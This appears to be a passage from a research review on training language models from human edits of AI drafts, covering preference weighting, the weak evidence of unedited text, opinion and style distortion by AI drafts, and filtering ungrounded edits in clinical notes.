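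Nine professional writers ranked 100 sets of three texts, each consisting of a draft and two automatic edits of it, and the researchers compared the rankings with the third model's scores. When two texts differed by at most half a point on the ten-point scale, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one 55% of the time, barely more than chance. When they differed by more than three points, the figure was 80%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those percentages correspond to reward differences of about 0.2 and 1.4. So a model trained on edits can estimate the strength of a preference, at least in the sense of how many experts would share it. However, this model was trained on the writers' scores as well as their edits, and it was not trained to predict the size of an edit.

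In a further test, the researchers applied each writer's edits to a paragraph one at a time, and the median predicted score rose by 0.2 with each edit. By this measure, more editing meant more improvement. However, the model had learned to distinguish original paragraphs from fully edited ones, so it would probably give a half-edited paragraph a score in between even if some of the edits made no difference to a reader.

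### Weighting pairs in training

*LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) is the clearest example of using edit size as a training target. It adapted a quality estimation model, which scores translations, to the work of LILT, a translation company. The original model barely penalized some errors that translators consider serious. For one sentence, the correct translation scored 85.91, and a version with a mistake in a seven-digit number scored 85.57.

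LILT has many post-edits but few ratings, so Hämmerl and colleagues made artificial ones. Each draft's score depends on how many short character sequences it shares with its post-edit. If a rule detects a major error behind a small change, the score drops further. They then standardized the scores within each client project, which should remove some of the differences between editors. They also trained on preference pairs, with the loss

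$$\max\big(0,\; m - (s_{y'} - s_y)\big)$$

where $s_{y'}$ and $s_y$ are the predicted scores of the post-edit and the draft. The required gap $m$ was 0.02 for every pair, however large the edit. The adapted model was markedly better at telling post-edits from drafts, and Hämmerl and colleagues argue that scores and pairs are both needed. Their correction for small but serious edits amounts to an admission that size alone is not enough.

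For models that write text, researchers have weighted pairs by other measures of strength, and they disagree about the direction. If $h$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss and $m$ is the strength of the preference, there are two simple ways to include it:

$$-\log \sigma(h - m) \qquad \text{or} \qquad -m \log \sigma(h)$$

Some losses require a wider reward gap for stronger preferences, and others give those preferences more weight. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compares both kinds, with preference strengths taken from existing ratings or inferred from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) instead gives more weight to pairs with a small difference in reward and less to pairs with a large one, on the grounds that pairs with a large difference are easy for the model and may make it overconfident. Under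 *DCRM*, a large edit counts against a pair unless the improvement is also large.

None of these methods uses human edits to set the strength of a preference. If a developer did so by using the number of changed words as $m$ in the second loss, a user who only trimmed the meeting email would count three times as much as one who only corrected the day. Fang and colleagues had a weighted distance that might have avoided this, but they rewarded only simulated acceptance when they trained a small model with reinforcement learning. The weighted distance still fell from 14.8 to 12.6. In their work on image descriptions, Yu and colleagues gave corrected words more weight than other words in the same pair, but they did not use this to weight one edit more than another. No one appears to have published an experiment in which a writing model learned from pairs weighted by the size or type of a human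 edit.

An experiment to test whether heavier editing shows a stronger preference would need a measure of preference strength that doesn't depend on the size of the edit. People could rate each draft before editing it, and afterward say which of their changes they would give up first. The editing tool would also have to keep the drafts they discarded, and several people would have to edit some of the same drafts so that researchers could separate the editor's habits from the draft's faults.

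Researchers could then train copies of one model on the same pairs, weighting the pairs differently for each copy: equally, by edit size, by edit type, by stated strength, and by the size weights shuffled at random among the pairs. If stated strength helped and size did no better than the shuffled weights, size would be a poor substitute for strength. If stated strength didn't help either, there would be little point in looking for a better distance measure. LAMP would allow an easy first attempt, since it already has the size and type of every edit and a score before and after. But the writers were paid to edit every paragraph, so the dataset contains no discarded drafts.

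## Whether text left unedited is text the person approves

Most of the text in a typical edit record is unchanged, and all four ways of using edits treat that text as acceptable. Imitation trains the model to repeat it, a preference pair provides no signal against it, it adds nothing to the edit distance, and CIPHER keeps its current description of the user's preferences when an edit is small. *DivEMT* (2022), a study of post-editing in several languages, describes machine translations that the editor left unchanged as "error-less".

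In the meeting email, the user kept the words "The meeting is moved to", but the record of their edits doesn't show why. They may approve of the phrase, or they may have been too rushed to fix it. They may not have noticed that "has been moved" would sound more natural. Or the draft may have kept other wordings from occurring to them, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Gröner and Chiou acknowledge that an unchanged summary in their experiment could mean either that the summary was good or that the editor was lazy. They excluded some people for not editing, and Baumler and colleagues excluded anyone who never changed a draft. A company that trained on its logs without a similar rule would count such people's drafts as approved text.

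### Errors that editors miss

For *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) had GPT-5 translate a British editorial into French twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that asked for varied, natural French. They randomly assigned one version to each of 12 translation students, who had 110 minutes to correct roughly 600 words. The students left 49.2% of the errors uncorrected in the plain version and 70.8% in the more idiomatic one. They had so much time that haste probably doesn't explain the missed errors. The idiomatic version had dropped the word "European" from one sentence, and three of the six students correcting that version didn't restore the word.

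The students had little training in post-editing, and the experiment used only one text. But the figures suggest how weak the evidence from unedited text can be. Suppose one sentence in ten contains an error, and editors leave 95% of the correct sentences and 70.8% of the faulty ones alone. The share of faulty sentences among those left unedited is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.708}{0.1 \times 0.708 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.076$$

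An editor's decision to leave a sentence alone would lower the chance of an error only from 10% to 7.6%.

Editors also disagree more about good drafts. In *Beyond Human-Only*, human editors and an automatic editor agreed 67.4% of the time on which segments of weaker translations needed correcting, but only 23.9% of the time for high-quality translations. As models improve, more text will go unedited, and the lack of an edit may be weaker evidence of quality.

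### Opinions that the writer did not quite hold

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether people correct a draft that misrepresents them. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals as a rating, bullet points and a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on one of these, and the researchers asked the participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

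The writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time. Most of those edits were minor, with a median similarity to the draft of 0.96, where 1 means identical. When asked which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone, they chose the AI paragraph, including any edits, in 63.0% of cases and their own paragraph in 15.7%. They said the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better in just over half of the cases where they chose it.

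Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing how they were written. The table compares AI's effect on readers' ratings with how acceptable the writers said such an effect would be. It leaves out cases where the writer preferred their own paragraph.

| Effect of AI assistance | Change in readers' rating, 0–100 scale | Acceptable to writers, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing seems clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
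| Writing seems more informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Writing seems more relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| Opinion seems more extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Readers also thought the writers were more confident, more optimistic, less angry and better educated. Judged against what the writers reported about themselves, these impressions were less accurate than the ones readers formed from the writers' own paragraphs. The distortions were about half as large when the model only had to rewrite or improve the writer's own paragraph.

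Anchoring can't fully explain why the writers edited so little, because they had put their opinions into their own words before seeing the draft. The writers may also have rushed, since they had little at stake. However, the distortions were similar when the researchers excluded topics that the writers knew or cared little about.

To test whether writers were unaware of the problem, Röttger and colleagues studied another 669 writers and warned some of them that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The warning had no reliable effect on how often writers edited or which paragraph they preferred. The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But a general warning doesn't show writers which words in their own paragraph sound extreme, so some may still have missed them.

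### Style that the writer did not notice

The 81 people in the study by Baumler and colleagues had more reason to edit, because they wanted the texts to sound like themselves. Their edits moved the drafts towards their own style by 0.55 standard deviations and away from the model's by 0.41, but the edited texts were still closer to the model's style than to their own, by 1.43 standard deviations. Each person's edited texts also resembled other participants' edited texts more than that person's unaided writing.

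The writers didn't notice this gap, and their ratings of how well the texts matched their style correlated at only 0.24 with the measured similarity.

Two of the texts show how much the editing varied. One person changed about a third of the words in an apology letter, switching to British spelling and admitting to "a bit of a scene in the restaurant". These edits moved an AI detector's score from almost certainly model-written to almost certainly human-written. Another participant changed about 9% of the words in a set of wedding vows, for example replacing "quick wit" with "love". The detector's score didn't change, and the vows measured slightly further from the participant's own style than before. A model trained on the edited vows as a correct answer would mostly learn to repeat its own writing.

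Baumler and colleagues note that the writers may have missed features of the model's style, or that the measure may pick up features writers don't care about. The comparison may also understate how personal the edited texts were, because the unaided samples came from different writing tasks.

### Post-editese

Translation researchers use the term "post-editese" for the features that distinguish edited machine translations from translations written from scratch. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) measured vocabulary variety as the number of distinct words divided by the total word count. Compared with human translations, variety was 1.2% to 4.8% lower in post-edits and 2.9% to 10.9% lower in raw machine output. In two of the three datasets, editors did only light editing and may have kept wording they would have liked to change, but the gap between post-edits and human translations was largest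 in the third dataset, where the editors did full editing.

Volkart and Bouillon (2024), in *Post-editors as Gatekeepers of Lexical and Syntactic Diversity*, studied translations from the everyday work of three organizations, including the European Investment Bank. They measured how many different ways translators rendered each source word $s$, and how evenly they used them:

$$H(s) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

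Here $p_i$ is the share of cases in which $s$ received its $i$-th translation. The result is 0 if translators always use the same word and 1 if they use two words equally often. In a sports organization's texts, "impact" scored 2.84 in human translations, 2.79 in post-edits and 0.24 in raw DeepL output.

Averaged over all content words, post-edits scored 1.5% to 7.8% lower than human translations, and raw output scored 22% to 26% lower. The researchers generated the raw output afterwards because the organizations hadn't kept the original drafts. Even so, professional editors appear to remove most of the uniformity of machine output, unlike the people writing about politics.

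Other studies find little difference. *Are post-editese features really universal?* (Volkart and Bouillon, 2023) found that post-editese features depend heavily on the language pair and the translation system. Toral describes an experiment from *Translationese and Post-editese* (Daems, De Clercq and Macken, 2017) in which neither translation students nor a classifier with 55 features could identify the post-edited texts. According to *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I* (2026), most studies have found no difference in quality either. But an edited translation can be accurate and readable and still contain words the editor wouldn't have chosen.

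Scourneau and De Faria Pires's experiment provides more direct evidence of this because it randomly assigned students an idiomatic or a plain draft to edit. The idiomatic draft's vocabulary was 5.6% more varied than the plain draft's. After editing, the difference was still 5.5%, although differences in sentence structure had largely disappeared. The students' final vocabulary therefore depended on which draft they received. The words they kept may have been acceptable to them, but supervised fine-tuning treats those words as the ones they would have chosen.

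The draft also affected the result when professional literary translators edited three models' Italian translations of passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) compared the edited versions with a published translation. Editing brought the total number of emotional words close to the published figure for all three models. Among the most emotional sentences, editing raised the number that matched the published translation's intensity from 5 to 8 in GPT-3.5's draft, but lowered it from 6 to 4 in the draft from Mistral, the weakest model. These numbers are very small, but the researchers suggest that a poor draft leaves editors too busy fixing errors to attend to style.

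### Taking acceptance at face value

One reply is that the person chose to use the text, and a default they accept may be what they would want on reflection. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study could compare the AI paragraph with their own and usually preferred the AI's. In later experiments, readers also trusted the AI-assisted writers with more money and found their paragraphs slightly more persuasive. Someone who wants to win an argument may not mind sounding more certain than they are.

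Baumler and colleagues found that 58 of 81 participants would rather edit a model's draft than write alone when style matters. They also warn that a tool pointing out remaining traces of the model's style could encroach on users' autonomy by prescribing how they should sound.

This is a good argument for letting people use the text, but a weaker one for training on every word. A writer who prefers one whole paragraph to another hasn't necessarily approved each phrase. Most of the political writers also said they didn't want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme, which conflicts with what they accepted. We can't tell from the experiment whether, on reflection, they would stand by that preference or by the text they accepted. Researchers could test this by showing writers how readers had judged both of their paragraphs and letting them edit and choose again.

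### Possible remedies

Röttger and colleagues tried to make the drafts less extreme in an experiment with 769 new writers. Without intervention, AI made opinions seem 7.4 points more extreme. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position lowered this to 6.2 points, but the change was not statistically significant.

Their other method used two models trained on readers' ratings. One predicted how extreme a draft would seem, and the other used the writer's bullet points to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have seemed. The system generated several drafts and chose the one that best matched the second prediction. This reduced the distortion to 3.4 points, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI paragraph fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The chosen drafts also seemed less confident and less clear, though writers had said they liked AI to improve clarity.

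The second model had learned from paragraphs people wrote without AI. PROSE also uses such samples. They are the most direct remedy for anchoring, though Gröner and Chiou expect that asking for them would make a tool less pleasant to use. Asking only occasionally would be less of a burden. But a person's unaided writing is better evidence of their style than of the text they want to send, since the political writers usually preferred the AI paragraph to their own.

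A developer could also give unchanged words less weight in training:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in \text{added}} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x, y'_{<i}) \;-\; w \sum_{i \in \text{kept}} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x, y'_{<i})$$

With $w = 1$ this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and with $w = 0$ the model learns only from words the person added. SALT instead counts kept words twice. The right weight depends on how reliably people change what they dislike. A company could estimate that reliability by asking users about a sample of passages they left alone, but none of these studies tested this.

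### Training on accepted drafts over several rounds

If a company repeatedly trains a model on drafts that its users accept, small effects could accumulate. None of these studies tested this by retraining a model on accepted drafts over several rounds.

Researchers have measured individual steps. Volkart and Bouillon cite a 2021 study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues in which translation systems used a less varied vocabulary than their training data. Post-editors restore much of the variety, but usually not all of it. If each round of training and editing lost 5% of the remaining variety, and no other human writing entered the data, about 60% would remain after ten rounds ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). The 5% is an assumption, and editors might change more as the text became more monotonous.

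Training a model to imitate the accepted drafts of the political paragraphs would preserve the added extremity but not necessarily increase it. Rewarding the model when writers accept or keep its text could increase it, because writers were less likely to prefer the paragraphs chosen to be less extreme. Users might edit less and less, and the company would see this as an improvement.

Misra and colleagues' contraction lemma instead predicts steady improvement, but it assumes that users have some minimum chance of reaching the best text from any draft. Anchoring makes that assumption less plausible.

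A company could find out which prediction is right by collecting a few unaided writing samples from the same users in every round. The model would be learning from the users if its drafts moved towards their original style, and the reverse would be true if the users' unaided writing moved towards the drafts.

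## Edits that add what the model could not have known

In the meeting email, the editor correctly changed "Thursday" to "Friday", but nothing in the prompt supports the change. A model trained on the edited email can only learn that the correct day is sometimes not the one in the prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the edited texts. If users changed the day in 5% of the emails a model drafted, a perfectly trained model would write a different day about 5% of the time, usually the wrong one. Always picking the most probable word removes this error. The problem is worse when edits regularly add the same kind of fact. If doctors add a recent lab result to most notes of a certain type, a lab result becomes the most probable continuation, and a model that wasn't given one will make one up.

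Other uses of the record have similar problems. DPO would train the model to prefer a day that isn't in the prompt, and a reward based on edit distance would penalize the model for a mistake it couldn't have avoided.

### How often clinicians add outside information

Jeong and colleagues studied how common ungrounded edits are in notes that a commercial product had drafted for 30,000 patient visits across more than 50 specialties. They looked at the part of each note that gives the diagnosis and the next steps.

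A language model flagged ungrounded edits in 57% of the notes. One of the researchers reviewed 20 notes and confirmed 80% of them, so an estimated 46% of notes (0.57 × 0.80) contain at least one ungrounded edit. With only 20 notes reviewed, the true figure could plausibly be from a third to just over half. It could also be higher, because the estimate doesn't include ungrounded edits that the language model missed. Even at the low end, these edits are too common for a developer to treat as occasional noise.

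Interviews with 30 clinicians in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* help explain where the added information comes from. The software drafts a note from what people say during the visit. When a patient points at a rash, some clinicians now say where it is out loud so that the software can record it. Others add details that insurers require, such as how many weeks of physical therapy a patient tried before surgery. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, note that most of these tools can't read the patient's chart, so they misspell names that the hospital's records spell correctly.

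Ungrounded edits are useful to developers even if they make bad training targets, because they show what information the model lacks. If the email assistant could read the user's calendar, the change to Friday would correct something it should have noticed. It is harder to give a model a clinician's unspoken judgement.

### Three distinctions

Jeong and colleagues sort each edit in three ways.

| Question about the edit | If yes | If no |
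|---|---|---|
| Does it change the medical content? | Clinical, such as correcting a dose | Non-clinical, such as turning prose into bullet points |
| Does the model's input support the change? | Grounded, such as adding a drug listed in earlier notes | Ungrounded, such as adding a lab result the model never received |
| Would most clinicians make it? | Global, such as correcting a diagnosis | Personal, such as preferring certain abbreviations |

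They ask about grounding only for clinical edits. An ungrounded edit isn't necessarily wrong and may well be the most important correction in the note. In the email, changing the day is an ungrounded content edit, but anyone with the same information would make it. Cutting "kindly" is a style edit and probably personal.

Earlier work on clinical notes didn't make these distinctions. Jeong and colleagues object that SALT, Yao and colleagues' method, treats every edit as a suitable target. Some edits are suitable, such as one in the SALT examples where an editor changed "Fish oil." to "Fish oil 2 capsules twice a day." The doctor had stated that dose in the conversation, so the model could have included it.

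### Simulated edits of real hospital records

Hospitals and companies don't publish real edits of clinical notes, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly artificial dataset. They started from 5,821 hospital stays in MIMIC-III, a research database of patient records. Three small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, read the notes written during each stay and drafted the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened to the patient. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written, first in content and then in style.

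Any detail added this way is one a clinician had chosen to record, even if it appears nowhere in the earlier notes. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and judged all of them reasonable.

However, the simulated edits are much heavier than typical real ones. Drafts by Qwen 2.5, one of the models, grew from 107 words to 305 on average, while the real edits used for SALT changed only about 6% of the tokens. The experiment may therefore overstate how much harm a company's real edits would do. Edits can also look ungrounded only because the supporting note is missing from MIMIC-III.

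### Undoing edits before training

The researchers reverse the unwanted edits and train on what remains. GPT-5.5 compares the draft with the edited text, lists the individual edits and labels each one using the three distinctions. A second step deletes unwanted additions, restores unwanted deletions and changes unwanted replacements back to the draft's wording. GPT-5.5 also repairs any broken sentences, although skipping this step made little difference to the results.

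This method would change the day in the email back to Thursday and keep the deletions, so the training target would be "The meeting is moved to Thursday. Please confirm." That text gives the wrong day for the meeting, but it is correct given the information the model had. If the method also reversed personal edits, it would probably restore "kindly" and "your attendance", which would undo the user's entire edit.

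Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned each of the three models on the raw edited summaries and on the filtered ones. The table shows two of their measures. MEDCON compares the medical terms in a model's summary with those in the clinician's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For this comparison, the researchers removed any claims that the earlier notes didn't support from the clinicians' summaries, so a model gained nothing by guessing them. The accuracy score, from 1 to 5, measures how well the earlier notes support a model's summary as a whole.

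| Model and measure | Before training | Raw edits | Ungrounded edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, MEDCON | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5, MEDCON | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1, MEDCON | 0.29 | 0.36 | – |
| Gemma 3, accuracy | 2.32 | 2.14 | 3.16 |
| Qwen 2.5, accuracy | 3.39 | 1.94 | 3.32 |
| Llama 3.1, accuracy | 2.92 | 1.95 | – |

Training on raw edits made all three models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less accurate. A company that measured only resemblance would have considered the training a success. Reversing the ungrounded edits kept nearly all of the gain in resemblance and avoided most or all of the loss in accuracy. The filtered results for Llama 3.1, which Jeong and colleagues report in a chart, follow the same general pattern.

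The same problem arises when people write from scratch, because they also include things the model can't know. Fine-tuning the models on summaries that clinicians had written without a draft also lowered every measure of how well the earlier notes supported the models' summaries.

Filtering depends on accurate labels. GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians on whether an edit was grounded in 75% to 80% of cases. To test the effect of missed edits, the researchers reversed different shares of the edits that GPT-5.5 had labelled ungrounded. Qwen's accuracy score was 1.94 with none reversed, 2.40 with half, 2.72 with three quarters and 3.32 with all of them. The last quarter accounted for more than 40% of the improvement, so a filter that misses one in four ungrounded edits loses much of the benefit.

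GPT-5.5 had also made the simulated edits, which may have helped it recognize them. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the labelling and filtering instead, Qwen's accuracy score recovered only to 2.85. That is still far better than the score from training on raw edits, but it suggests the main results are somewhat optimistic.

Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for 10 hospital stays, judging only whether the earlier notes supported them. After training on raw edits, the model's summary was less well supported than the untrained model's in 8 of the 10 cases. When ungrounded edits were reversed before training, the summary was better supported than the untrained model's in 3 cases, less well supported in 1 and about equal in 6. When personal edits were reversed as well, it was better supported in 5 cases and less well supported in 4. Ten cases are enough to confirm the harm from raw edits, but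 too few to show which of the two filters works better.

### Whether personal edits are noise

The label "personal" was unreliable. GPT-5.5 agreed with the nurse practitioners on only 13 of 25 edits, or 52%. It had labelled about half of the sampled edits global and the rest personal, so guessing would have done about as well. The three experts who judged each edit were unanimous on only 64% of them.

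For Qwen and Llama, reversing both the ungrounded edits and the edits labeled personal gave the best-supported summaries, but these resembled the clinicians' summaries less than when only the ungrounded edits were reversed. Jeong and colleagues conclude that some of the edits labeled personal were useful. Since the labels were close to guesses, we can't tell from the experiment what removing truly personal edits would do.

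Whether a personal edit is noise depends on who will use the model. If half of a hospital's doctors turn prose into bullet points and the other half do the reverse, a model trained on all their edits cannot predict which format the next doctor wants. In an assistant for one doctor, the same edits are what Gao and colleagues' method is designed to find. A developer could also keep them in a shared model's training data and include the doctor's identity or a description of their style in the prompt, so that the model learns when to use each format. Jeong and colleagues leave adapting models with personal edits to later work.

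In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) study drafted replies to patients' messages and argue for adapting models to individual clinicians. They fine-tuned three small models on 144,000 earlier conversations from one hospital. On average, the resulting drafts contained only 16% of the content of an expert's reply, and 15% of the drafts' content matched that reply. Differences between clinicians probably explain part of this mismatch, but facts the models didn't have may contribute too. The test replies also came from paid experts with unlimited time, while the training replies came from busy clinics.

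Many edits reflect the needs of a group rather than of one person or everyone. In *Editing with AI*, nine eye doctors answered questions about cataract surgery, and much of their editing adapted generic answers to Indian practice and to what their patients expected. One specialist in the interviews complained that the drafts sounded as if a general internist had written them. Such edits would be useful for training a model for a single country or specialty, but would add noise if the model were meant for every hospital.

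The text of an edit often doesn't show which kind it is. Guo and colleagues examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Of these, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication. Only 7% swapped everyday words for medical terms or the reverse, a kind of edit that Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) study in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*. Only 4% changed how certain a statement sounded, as when a clinician replaced "due to" with "likely due to". These figures understate changes of style, because the researchers had no label for formatting. They also say they can't tell from the text whether an edit reflects personal style, local rules or caution about risk.

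Clinicians in several specialties told the interviewers that they hedge with phrases like "likely due to", partly for legal protection, so this edit may not be the personal habit it looks like. Comparing many edits by many people would be a better test than one labelled edit. A change is personal if one doctor makes it repeatedly and colleagues with similar drafts don't, but it belongs in a template for rheumatology if all the rheumatologists make it.

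### Common edits can still be undesirable

A model may be better off not learning some edits, even when they are grounded and common. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes for 251 terms that can portray patients negatively. They found at least one in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians' edits introduced such terms into 4,074 sections that had none and removed them completely from 2,371.

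The list is broad, and its most frequent matches include "control", "failure" and "states", which are often harmless in a medical note. But clinicians also added "unreliable", "poor historian" and "nonadherence". If a patient really did miss doses, a filter for ungrounded edits would keep "nonadherence". A developer who wants to avoid such language has to address it separately, because it comes from the same clinicians whose corrections the model is supposed to learn.

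### Consent and privacy

Training on clinical edits uses information about at least the patient and the clinician, neither of whom provided it to train a model. The published studies handle patients' consent differently. Yao and colleagues describe their main dataset as 63,000 conversations recorded with consent and stripped of identifying details. For privacy reasons, they didn't show human raters the notes that users had edited. Zhou and colleagues had a waiver of patient consent and of the authorization otherwise required by HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Their university's review board approved the study, which analysed existing notes and didn't train a model to write them. Jeong and colleagues designed their categories using the 30,000 real notes, with identifying details removed, and trained only on the simulated edits.

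In the interviews, clinicians asked for clearer rules on when and how to get a patient's consent to the recording, and for a standard process for every visit. A patient who agrees to a recording that helps a doctor write a note has not obviously agreed to let a company train on the edited note. Ungrounded edits widen the difference because they can add facts that nobody mentioned during the recording. A model can reproduce such facts only by inventing or memorizing them, so reversing these edits before training should help with privacy as well as accuracy.

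A company that wants to separate one doctor's habits from those of a whole specialty has to record who made each edit. The same interview study recommends "controlled learning from prior edits" to spare clinicians repeated corrections. That would require storing each clinician's edit history, including mistakes they corrected late or missed, and clinicians worried about legal liability may reasonably ask who else can read it.
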